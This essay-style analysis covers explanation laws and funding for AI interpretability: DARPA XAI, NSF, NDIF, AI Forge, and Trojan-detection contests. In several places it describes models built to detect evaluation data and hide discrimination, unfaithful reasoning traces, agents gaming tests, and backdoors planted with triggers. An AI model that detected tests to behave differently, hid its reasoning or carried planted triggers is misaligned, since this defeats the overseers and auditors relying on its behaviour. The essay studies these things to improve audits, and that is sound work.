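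A dishonest company could go further and design a model to mislead the tools that explain it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex when they processed real people's data. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by feeding it artificial data, which often looks slightly unnatural. The models detected such data and switched to a harmless rule, so the explanations often attributed the models' decisions to an irrelevant factor. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in much the same way, using software that detected the tests and reduced emissions.

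Post-hoc explanations can still be accurate. FinRegLab, a research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on lending models. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), found that some tools could identify the factors behind refusals fairly reliably, though quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose. This is encouraging for banks that want to explain their refusals honestly, but less reassuring for regulators, who also have to consider banks that don't.

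More recent studies have found similar problems in language models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but the results give companies reason to be wary of complying by asking a language model to explain itself.

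Interpretability tools can fail Adebayo's test too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) ran sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models, at least by the usual automated scores. A regulator who accepted readable features as proof of understanding could be misled by features from a model that had learned nothing.

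### An experiment in writing an explanation rule

Much of the trouble comes from laws that do not define a good explanation. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Yale and Oberlin tried to write a better rule in a ten-week project led by two undergraduates. A sociology student drafted the policy, and a computer science student tried to comply with it. A doctoral student and a professor advised each undergraduate. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues presented the results in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* at FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

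After a week of background reading, the team went through seven weekly rounds. In each round, the policy student drafted rules, and the engineering student then produced explanations and evidence for medical or financial models, such as those predicting heart disease or loan defaults. She often also looked for loopholes by designing an obviously bad model or explanation that still met the rules. The whole team discussed what had gone wrong, and the policy student wrote another draft.

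The early drafts were vague. One called for developers to indicate the "confidence" of each output, but the engineers did not know whether this meant the model's own probability, the model's accuracy or something about the explanation tool. The next draft used more technical language but was still ambiguous, and a later one relied on "industry best practices", but there were none. The team eventually dropped the idea of indicating confidence. It also dropped a limit of three lines of 12-point type, which was easy to check but made the explanations worse.

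By the seventh week, the draft stated its purpose and audience, gave examples of acceptable methods, and required developers to describe when people should not rely on the tool. The team concluded that useful rules could be produced in about two months, though it did not settle on one policy to recommend. It also came to see experiments with human users as important evidence, because only such experiments can show whether people understand an explanation.

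The project is good evidence that repeated attempts to comply can expose bad wording, and regulators could copy the method cheaply. It is weak evidence that the resulting rules would work, because the team judged its own drafts, used public datasets, and never dealt with a company that had money at stake. The seventh draft also did not require proof that the explanations were effective.

Nahar and colleagues also suggest that regulators may recognise a bad explanation even if they cannot define a good one. In one round, the engineering student deliberately built a biased model for predicting sepsis, and the policy team could tell from her explanation that something was wrong. Clumsy explanations like hers are easier to catch than the ones Slack and colleagues produced, which were false but looked reasonable. A test with human users would not have caught those, because people can fully understand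 a false explanation.

### What the EU code asks of frontier developers

The EU's code for general-purpose AI comes closer to interpretability than any of the explanation duties. It is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Commission could start enforcing the Act's duties for general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

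The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* refers in several places to models' internals or to the reasoning they write out, but it never uses the word "interpretability".

| What the code covers | Status for companies that sign |
|---|---|
| Giving internal and outside evaluators adequate access before release, including to internal activity "as appropriate" | Access required, but access to internals only where appropriate |
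| Giving outside evaluators access after release, including to written reasoning | Required, with exceptions; no mention of internal activity |
| Treating a lack of "explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk | Required as part of identifying risks |
| Making sure that test results are valid, for example with reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | Validity required; this technique optional |
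| Making written reasoning more transparent, or removing training data that could make it unfaithful | Optional examples of safety measures |
| Monitoring reasoning that a company hides from outsiders | Optional example of monitoring after release |
| Telling the EU's AI Office about important changes, for example if a model's reasoning becomes harder to read | Reporting required; this item is an example |
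| Advancing the state of the art in AI safety | Encouraged |

The first row matters most. It covers activations (the model's internal activity) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output). Evaluators need both for much interpretability work, and outsiders rarely get them for frontier models. But a company can argue that such access is not appropriate, and the code tells companies to consider the security risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) likewise lists activations and gradients only as examples of adequate access. A company can also do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

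The code could also become more demanding over time. Companies must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, beyond common practice. If interpretability became the best available way to test for hidden goals, companies might have to use it even if the code's text stayed the same. The code also lists "model organisms", which are models with planted flaws, among its suitable methods. Companies could use these to measure how often their audits detect such flaws, although the code doesn't require them to.

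A company that signs must justify to the AI Office why its model's risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case. One regulator can therefore question the evidence, but the public may see only a summary, which leaves independent researchers largely dependent on what companies choose to publish.

American state laws on frontier models focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

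### Whether the duties increased research

The GDPR prompted some research. The clearest example is *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell whose subtitle refers to the law. It proposes telling people the smallest change that would have altered the decision, such as an extra 5,000 euros of income. The proposal was influential, and the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling accepts something similar. But as the title makes clear, the proposal's appeal was that nobody had to understand the model's internals.

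The FAccT study also began with the ambiguity of a European mandate, the GDPR, but a subsidy from the US National Science Foundation helped pay for it.

It is much harder to say how much research the duties added overall, because none of the studies discussed above isolates the effect. LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, between the GDPR's adoption and the date it began to apply. During the same years, machine learning was growing rapidly and the US military's research agency was funding work on explanation. A rise in the number of papers could have come from the law, the growth of the field or the funding. American lenders had a duty to explain for about 40 years before research on explanation took off, which suggests that a duty does little for research while simple models are good enough.

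Researchers might be able to run a better test in South Korea once its ministry starts issuing fines. They could compare companies whose systems barely qualify as high-impact with similar companies whose systems fall just short, and see which spend more on explanation research. They would have to watch for companies that redesign a product to stay out of the category.

The research mostly does not support safety claims. An explanation of a loan model's decision divides responsibility among a fixed list of inputs with obvious meanings, and a hidden goal would not appear on that list. The most useful contribution to safety may be the tests that exposed bad explanations, because researchers can apply the same tests to interpretability tools.

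Legal duties to explain decisions could have helped more if regulators had regularly checked explanations against models. Regulators mostly wait for complaints, and a rejected applicant cannot know whether the reasons in a letter are the real ones. Companies therefore have good reason to make explanations clear and cheap to produce, but much less reason to make them faithful to the model, which is the measurement problem that economic theory predicts.

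### A different purpose

The main purpose of these laws is contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision, so supporters can fairly object that the laws were never meant to advance science. Someone who learns that a bank refused them a loan because of an unpaid debt can point out that the debt belongs to somebody else. Kang makes a similar argument about South Korea, where applicants who do not know that a bank used AI have little chance of questioning the result. For challenging a decision, a short explanation in terms of income and debt is better than a detailed account of a network's internal activity.

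The objection is a good reason not to call the laws failures, but it does not excuse unfaithful explanations. A person told to reduce a debt when income was the real problem may spend a year on the wrong thing. The objection also means that lawmakers who want evidence about hidden goals should not simply extend these laws to frontier models. Nahar and colleagues found that a rule needs a clear purpose and audience before anyone can decide what evidence it should require. A rejected borrower needs a reason in plain language, while an auditor looking for a hidden goal needs access to the model and methods with a known error rate.

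## What government research grants for interpretability have produced

Government grants have paid for tools for studying open models, methods for explaining image classifiers, and unusually large experiments on whether explanations help people. They have not yet produced a method that can support the claim that a frontier model has no hidden goal. AI Forge, the newest American programme, asks for work that comes closer to this, but its public pages listed no awards in autumn 2026. Grants seem to have added most where they paid for things companies had little reason to supply, such as access for outside researchers.

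### Who pays for interpretability research now

Frontier developers probably pay for most interpretability research on the largest models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have specialist teams, but neither publishes a separate budget for them, so any estimate of total spending would be a guess.

Private investment in interpretability is easier to count than government grants. Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools, announced funding rounds of $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical AI safety research, of which interpretability was one part.

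Public funding is modest compared with private investment. The largest completed American programme cost about $73 million over four years, roughly half of Goodfire's 2026 funding round, and it covered many kinds of explanation besides interpretability. But Goodfire's investors expect products that customers will buy, and developers can keep their findings to themselves, so even a small grant can add something if it pays for work that neither investors nor developers would choose.

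### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began planning its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015. Research started in May 2017 and ended in 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the goal as AI whose decisions end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. An intelligence analyst, for example, would know when to act on an AI system's recommendation and when to ignore it.

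DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), a budget document, lists $11.1 million for XAI in fiscal year 2017. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019, and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These figures add up to the $73 million. The true total is uncertain because this sum leaves out 2021 and because DARPA does not always get what it requests, as in 2019, when it requested $22 million.

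DARPA chose eleven teams to develop explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, describes three strategies. Some teams built models whose structure people could follow, and others modified neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers. A third group experimented on existing models from the outside and fitted simpler models to their behaviour, which is post-hoc explanation. XAI therefore paid for much work that would not count as interpretability today.

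The programme also lost its best chance to compare the methods. DARPA originally planned to have every team test its system on one of two common problems, one in data analysis and the other in autonomous systems. Its March 2019 budget document still included tests on problems selected by the government, but the managers instead let teams work on many different problems. The Naval Research Laboratory then scored how well each team had designed its user studies. These scores could help identify poorly designed studies but did not measure which explanation method worked best or whether its explanations were faithful to the model.

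### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in XAI's experiments, roughly 1,900 of them guided by a researcher. Such testing was unusual, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory has since reported that researchers who claim to make AI understandable to people often never test their explanations on people.

The results were mixed. According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and users who had to work hard to understand an explanation could perform worse.

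One team had participants play a specially designed StarCraft II game, first alone, then with AI help but no explanations, and finally with both. Players did better if they used the AI for what it was good at, so they had a reason to learn its strengths and weaknesses. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that users began with "impressively wrong mental models" of the AI, and that those who understood it better also worked with it better.

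Simply showing people an explanation often achieved little. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* reports limited benefits from its team's trials of heat maps, sentences and lists of features in tasks such as teaching people to identify bird species. The team turned to interactive explanations after seeing other teams get better results with them. Another team gave participants a structured procedure for reviewing an AI's decisions, modelled on the reviews soldiers hold after an exercise. These participants found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning than people without the procedure, and raised proportionally fewer false alarms.

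That last result is relevant to audits because the study measured both missed flaws and false alarms. It also suggests that a funder could improve audits by paying for better procedures as well as better tools. AuditBench's agent had a similar problem, often failing to follow up good evidence from its tools.

In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, researchers used well-chosen examples of what an algorithm had learned to explain its decisions to radiologists. The algorithm was built to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. After seeing the explanations, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's actual condition, so they had evidently learned some of its tendencies, including its mistakes. But predicting a model's ordinary answers would not reveal a hidden goal.

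### What lasted from XAI

The XAI project most similar to an audit for hidden goals involved poisoned image classifiers. An attacker trains such a model to give a wrong answer when a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the image, and to behave normally otherwise. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool that generates altered images. A person can search these images for possible triggers and then test the triggers on the model. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated detection systems alone.

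The researchers knew which backdoors the models contained because they worked with TrojAI, another government programme, which supplies models with known backdoors. They found that a rough imitation of the trigger was often enough to set off the wrong behaviour, which makes backdoors easier to find but also easier for other attackers to exploit. Their work supports the claim that a person with the right tool can detect some planted backdoors in small image models. This may not extend to hidden goals in language models, which need not have a trigger that a person could draw.

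Other XAI teams worked on "network dissection", which identifies the concept that each unit in an image model responds to. This is interpretability in the strict sense, and an early method related to today's search for features. David Bau, who helped develop it, now directs the National Deep Inference Fabric. The programme therefore influenced current research partly through the people it supported, so counting only its papers and tools would understate its influence.

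The methods that developers now use on frontier models, such as sparse autoencoders and tools that translate internal activity into text, mostly originated elsewhere. XAI ended before chatbots became widely used, and it aimed to help the users of AI systems more than their developers. Its managers believed it stimulated research inside and outside the programme. This is plausible, but nobody has compared the funded teams with similar teams that DARPA rejected, as Howell did for energy grants. The managers also acknowledged that researchers still needed better ways to measure whether an explanation works.

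Research on explaining models can also make them more capable, one of the unwanted side effects described in economic theory. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used techniques developed for explanation to check whether a classifier was using the right parts of an image, and to correct some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 per cent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft.

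DARPA describes a later programme, Assured Autonomy, as an outgrowth of XAI. Its budget for fiscal years 2018 to 2020 was about $59 million, including the amount requested for 2020. Its researchers worked on mathematical proofs about systems that learn, monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions, and assurance cases, which are much the same as safety cases. They had to show that a learning system would behave safely, so their work was closer to safety claims than that of most XAI teams. But they studied autonomous vehicles and similar machines. Engineers can write down many of the safety requirements for such machines, whereas nobody has managed to write "has no hidden goal" as a condition that a computer can check.

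### NSF grants for safety research

In October 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the first awards from its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, totalling $10.9 million for 11 projects. Philanthropists shared the programme's cost, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for it.

Interpretability does not seem to have been the main subject of the NSF programme. The examples ExecutiveGov gives are safety-aware learning algorithms and two projects on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Such work might support a claim that a robot will stay within set limits, but it reveals little about a language model's goals. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set a second deadline in January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. A small programme that closes after two rounds can fund good papers,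 but it gives young researchers little reason to build careers around its subject.

### Access to the inside of large models

The NSF's clearest contribution to interpretability is a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). When the NSF announced the award, it said academic researchers had no comparable way to observe the internal computations of the most advanced language models.

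The main obstacle was hardware. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Just loading the model requires at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few university groups can reserve that much equipment for one experiment.

NDIF keeps a shared copy of the model running. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer using free software called NNsight, and NDIF runs it remotely and returns the results. For example, the researcher might record the model's internal activity while it reads true and false statements, train a probe on the recordings, and then alter the activity to see whether the model's answers change. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, users can also load other open models on request, including versions saved partway through training. These saved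 versions could help researchers find out when a model acquires an unwanted goal.

According to HigherGov's summary of the award, the service is run with the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre and aims to make experiments transparent and repeatable. This addresses the requirement that outsiders be able to check a safety claim. If a developer released an open model and claimed that a particular feature controlled its honesty, researchers without a supercomputer could use the service to try to reproduce the finding.

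Researchers have also gained tools and experience from the project. NDIF asks its users to cite a 2025 paper from a leading machine-learning conference. One of the paper's 20 authors, Samuel Marks, was also the lead author of Anthropic's auditing game. The grant did not pay for that experiment, but the overlap suggests that academic infrastructure and company audits draw on the same small group of people.

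NDIF's main limitation is that it offers only open models, and Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024. More money for processors would let NDIF host newer open models, but not closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

The same limitation applies to the National AI Research Resource, the NSF's wider programme for sharing computing power. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the NSF plans to spend $35 million a year for up to five years on a centre to run it. The total could reach $175 million, more than twice XAI's known budget, but it would support AI research of every kind, some of which will presumably help people build more capable models.

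### How AI Forge began

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for DARPA, working with the NSF and the testing centre then called CAISI, to lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. This became AI Forge, whose organisers held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced 15 research challenges on 1 June, almost a year after the plan, and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do.

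The economic argument for AI Forge is that markets neglect this kind of research. Marge (2026), the programme's manager, says in the presentation *Frontier AI for National Security*, "The market will not solve this organically." In *AI Forge*, the report that sets out the challenges, DARPA also hopes to reduce the risk of this research enough for companies to invest in it themselves, so that public money attracts private money instead of replacing it.

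The report defines interpretability as making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI systems understandable to humans. This definition covers more than the study of a model's internal workings, so DARPA could include five quite different challenges.

| First-cycle interpretability challenge | What researchers would do | Does it require access to internals? | Most likely use in a safety claim |
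|---|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Find the mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how they behave under stress | Yes | Evidence for or against a hidden goal |
| Failures over long tasks | Trace a failure back through many earlier interactions | No | Explaining an incident afterwards |
| Automated interpretability | Generate explanations for different users and keep verifying them | Not always | Checking that explanations are faithful |
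| AI agents | Trace an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory | Partly | Investigating suspicious behaviour |
| AI for scientific discovery | Judge AI research that exceeds human expertise | No | Little direct use |

The first challenge, the most relevant to hidden goals, calls for testable claims about causes, because methods that show only correlations would do little to help an operator when a system misbehaves. The third addresses a danger that most explanation laws ignore, that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and make people trust a system too much. Both are better specifications than XAI had, but DARPA sets no target in either, such as a minimum detection rate on planted flaws.

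Under AI control, the report also lists the challenge of developing tests that credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in use. The results would be evidence for an assurance case that also draws on interpretability, monitoring and containment. The report notes that capable agents may learn to recognise a test and "game" it. Credible tests would provide something close to the kind of evidence that METR found lacking in Anthropic's risk report.

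### How an AI Forge grant works

DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities to its original request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which described projects costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more, with several awards expected each year. The first cycle had tighter rules. Each project lasted 12 months and could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. Ten such projects, across all three subjects, would cost up to $15 million.

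Each university can submit only one five-page abstract per cycle, addressing one challenge. A council that includes DARPA and the NSF picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, negotiates the contracts.

The limit of one abstract spreads opportunities across many institutions and keeps the number of proposals manageable. But a university with three strong interpretability groups has to choose among them, and then between interpretability and the other subjects. Researchers can partly avoid this by joining another university's bid. A US citizen or permanent resident must lead every project, and foreign team members need government approval before the pitch.

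Several grant rules favour open science. DARPA, for example, wants teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, so that anyone can use and check it. Sharing also spreads the benefits beyond the funded teams, which is the right aim for public money because taxpayers have already paid for the research. A company might reasonably keep the same result secret.

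A team must show results to the council after a year, whereas XAI's teams had about four years. Short projects suit a field in which a leading method can go out of fashion within months, but they are less suited to the slow work of training hundreds of flawed models and checking how many an audit misses. This deadline gives teams some reason to choose a striking new tool over a dull measurement, the same distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

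Limited access to frontier models may be the main weakness. Marge's slides list model credits and computing among the resources that the forum will bring together, and GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the credits they need. Credits normally let a team send prompts to a model and read its answers. The challenge on causal interpretability also requires access to a model's internal activity, which the published rules do not provide for. Unless companies grant that access separately, academic teams will probably study the internals of open models and only the outward behaviour of frontier models.

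Companies also have some influence over the research. Universities that answered DARPA's request had to agree to let company representatives read their responses as part of the technical review. Marge's slides list project selection among the tasks of the forum's advisers, who include frontier developers. Developers' advice is valuable because they know a lot about which ideas are feasible, but they may be less enthusiastic about a project to measure how often their own audits fail. DARPA could reduce this conflict of interest by reserving some grants for evaluations that developers don't help choose.

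### The second cycle and the missing awards

DARPA has revised the challenges every six months, as it promised. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, down from 15. They now cover four subjects, including a new one, "AI assurance", and interpretability has two challenges instead of five. One is to predict emerging failures, and the other is to find what caused a failure and how to correct it.

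The new list is more practical, a shift similar to recent ones at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also moves the evaluation of AI-generated science out of interpretability, where it fit poorly. Under assurance, researchers must find ways to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change, which is close to asking for safety cases. However, a project could meet either of the new interpretability challenges by predicting ordinary failures, without looking for a hidden goal.

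The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. When the platform listed 129 participating institutions, it showed no active projects or published outcomes. The page for the second cycle, posted before a new schedule was due on 23 October, lists no awards either. The council may have chosen winners without publicising them, but 12-month projects that began in autumn 2026 would not finish until autumn 2027.

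So far, AI Forge has produced a research agenda and a register of interested universities. Both have some value, though neither provides evidence about any model. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that shared Marge's launch letter, describes the conversation between government, academia and industry as crucial for getting alignment research into military use. NSF officials also emphasise the links the programme creates between companies, universities and intelligence agencies.

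### British and Chinese programmes

The UK AI Security Institute has moved faster and funds a broader range of research. It launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors, and the institute had announced 60 grants. The eligible fields include economics and complexity theory as well as interpretability, so the total is a poor guide to how much interpretability receives. Most of the projects are too recent to judge.

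Some of the money comes from companies whose models the research may criticise. The arrangement resembles AI Forge in this respect, although it is easier to keep a company from influencing the results when it provides money than when it provides access to its models.

China's main programme has a different purpose, which is to replace "black box" algorithms with methods that researchers understand and can apply in many fields. Through it, the National Natural Science Foundation of China funds research on "explainable and general" AI methods, with larger grants of around 3 million yuan (roughly $400,000). Explanation here is partly a way to build better AI, as it was in some of XAI's projects. The programme's papers could still contain useful methods, but an auditor would have to adapt them and measure their error rates.

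### From research outputs to safety claims

Government grants for interpretability have done much better at producing papers, tools and trained researchers, which grant reports usually count, than at producing information about how often a method fails, on which models, and who has checked. A regulator needs that information to decide whether a model is safe.

| Programme | Main outputs | Contribution to a safety claim so far |
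|---|---|---|
| XAI | User studies, a software toolkit and explanation methods | Detection of some planted backdoors in small image models |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 11 projects in the first round | Possible support for narrow claims about particular systems |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Remote access to open models, with free software | Lets outsiders test claims about those models |
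| AI Forge | Research challenges and a register of universities | None yet |
| UK Alignment Project | 60 grants | Too early to judge |

This comparison is a little unfair to the older programmes, because nobody asked XAI's teams to look for hidden goals in language models. It is also unreasonable to expect basic research to produce a safety case within a few years. But funders could make the later steps more likely by requiring each team to test its method on both flawed and unflawed models and to publish its error rates. XAI gave up its shared tests, and AI Forge has not yet announced any.

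When researchers publish their failures, the rest of the field can learn from them. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders probably saved other groups a good deal of wasted work. Companies have no obligation to release such findings, but government funders can require grant recipients to publish them.

### What grants should buy when AI can do the research

Grants have traditionally paid mostly for people. The budget for an AI Forge project, for example, covers professors, postdoctoral researchers, students and their tuition. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that grant money may soon be better spent on things other than labour, for at least some kinds of safety research.

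In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

"Well-characterized" is an important qualification, because the agents could try an idea, measure whether the model deceived people less often, and try again. Hidden goals can't be measured this way except in models with planted flaws, so an agent might only become very good at finding the planted kind. The study also used small models, so it is unclear whether the methods would work on frontier models. Still, it is strong evidence that AI can make progress on a safety problem once someone has built a good test for it.

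Choosing what to work on seems harder. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With only 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

If human experts disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of pairs, a grant panel choosing among five-page abstracts will reject some of the better ideas. Funding several competing approaches to the same problem is therefore safer than funding only one.

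Together, the two studies support spending relatively more on evaluation. A shared set of models with and without flaws, much larger than AuditBench, would let human and AI researchers measure whether their audits work. No single developer has much reason to build one for everyone else, and AI labour would make it more valuable because researchers could test far more methods on it. Parts of the set would need to be kept hidden and regularly replaced, because agents that can try thousands of methods will also find ways to score well without detecting real flaws.

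Computing is the next priority, since automated researchers run on processors and every experiment on a large model needs more of them. A general computing grant could speed up work on capabilities, so funders would do better to tie computing to particular audits or provide it through a service such as NDIF. Grants should still pay for people who can decide which questions matter, design tests that are hard to game and notice when a good score is meaningless. AI Forge could make this change without new legislation by offering its next applicants a common set of flawed models and paying some of them to improve the set.

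## Prizes, challenges and purchase commitments

Prizes and purchase commitments pay only for success, so a government can offer them without knowing which line of research will work, but it has to define success in advance. Recent contests show that organisers can define success for planted flaws, but entrants can score well without learning much about how a model works. A government prize for finding hidden goals is feasible, and its most useful product might be the test, because a regulator could use it later.

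### Who pays for failure

A grant-maker loses its money if the research fails, but a prize-giver loses very little. In a 2025 contest on abstract puzzles, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and the best scored 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Nobody won the grand prize, so the entrants bore most of the cost of their failed attempts. AI Forge's pitch days resemble prize contests, but the winners receive money for research they have yet to do.

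Prizes shift the risk of failure to the entrants, which reduces the number of teams that can compete. Suppose a prize is worth $10 million and a serious attempt costs $1 million. A team that cares only about money should enter if its chance of winning is above 10 per cent, so about ten equally good teams will take part, and nine will lose $1 million each. Few university groups can afford to risk that much, however good their ideas. Prizes work better when attempts are cheap, or when losing teams still gain a reputation or a product they can sell.

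The test also has to be harder to fool than a grant panel's judgement, because the whole payment depends on it. The research group EleutherAI (2026) demonstrated the problem using 60 trivia questions that Google's Gemma 3 27B model reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong. It paired every question with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer, which is a lie in the first group and true in the second.

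Three other language models read these conversations and scored each reply for dishonesty. Their AUROC, the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer, was between 0.66 and 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The judges apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, since models trained on similar text tend to know similar things. A detector that works this way could win a contest based on trivia but would not help detect lies about a goal that only the suspect model knows about.

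### Robot cars and a vaccine

In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless car over about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best car covered just over 7 miles, so DARPA awarded nothing and doubled the prize. The next year, five cars completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's team won. In 2007, six cars finished a harder contest on streets with other traffic, but by then DARPA was also giving 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance.

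Success in DARPA's desert race was easy to recognise and hard to fake. The teams received the exact route only about two hours before the start, so nobody could build a car for that route alone.

The best-known purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to manufacturers that would supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), economists who had worked on the idea, report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

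The commitment's contribution to this is disputed. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and versions better suited to poor countries were already in late development. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that much of the money went to two large companies for vaccines they would have made anyway. Kremer and colleagues had no control group, but they point out that pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate about five years sooner than coverage for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The commitment therefore probably sped up supply more than invention.

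For interpretability, a government might promise to pay part of the price of the first 500 audits that use a method proven to find hidden goals. Auditing companies could borrow against that promise. But no such method exists yet, so they would have to invest for years while relying on a promise that a later government might try to get out of. They would also need developers to give them access to their models.

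### Contests to find planted Trojans

The first large contests used Trojans, which are backdoors activated by a trigger. The NeurIPS conference hosted two Trojan Detection Challenges. In 2022, entrants received many small image classifiers and had to identify which ones contained a Trojan. Scoring used AUROC.

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. The organisers trained the models to produce particular harmful texts in response to a thousand trigger phrases, then gave entrants some of the texts and asked for the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan and colleagues, 2024), a paper by participants, reports that the best methods scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers, roughly the same as random sentences in a similar style. Yet the leading entrants could nearly always find some other phrase that produced the harmful text.

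Those entrants used the models' internals only to calculate which changes of wording would make the harmful text more likely. They did not need to understand how the models stored the Trojans. The results help attackers, and defenders who want to know whether a model can be made to misbehave, but they reveal little about the Trojans that had been planted.

The 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tried to measure human understanding. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier with 16 Trojans. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, and some were styles, such as the texture of jelly beans. Others were ordinary objects. A fork in a photograph, for example, could make the model report a cicada. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) explains that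 researchers had planted the original 12 Trojans by briefly retraining the model on doctored data.

Entrants produced pictures or captions to help people identify these 12 triggers. The organisers showed these entries to 100 crowdworkers, who chose from eight possible triggers. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49 per cent. Yun's team set a new record, although style triggers remained very hard to identify.

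The other four triggers, which the organisers kept secret, were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four.

| Entry | Secret triggers found | How the method used the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 of 4 | Trained an image generator to make patches that fool the model |
| Nicolson | 4 of 4 | Measured how sensitive the model is to named concepts |
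| Moore and colleagues | 3 of 4 | Reconstructed a likely trigger, then improved the picture with an image generator |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 of 4 | Built images that strongly activate a chosen output |
| Nguyen | 1 of 4 | Used an earlier method that searches for natural images to paste into others |

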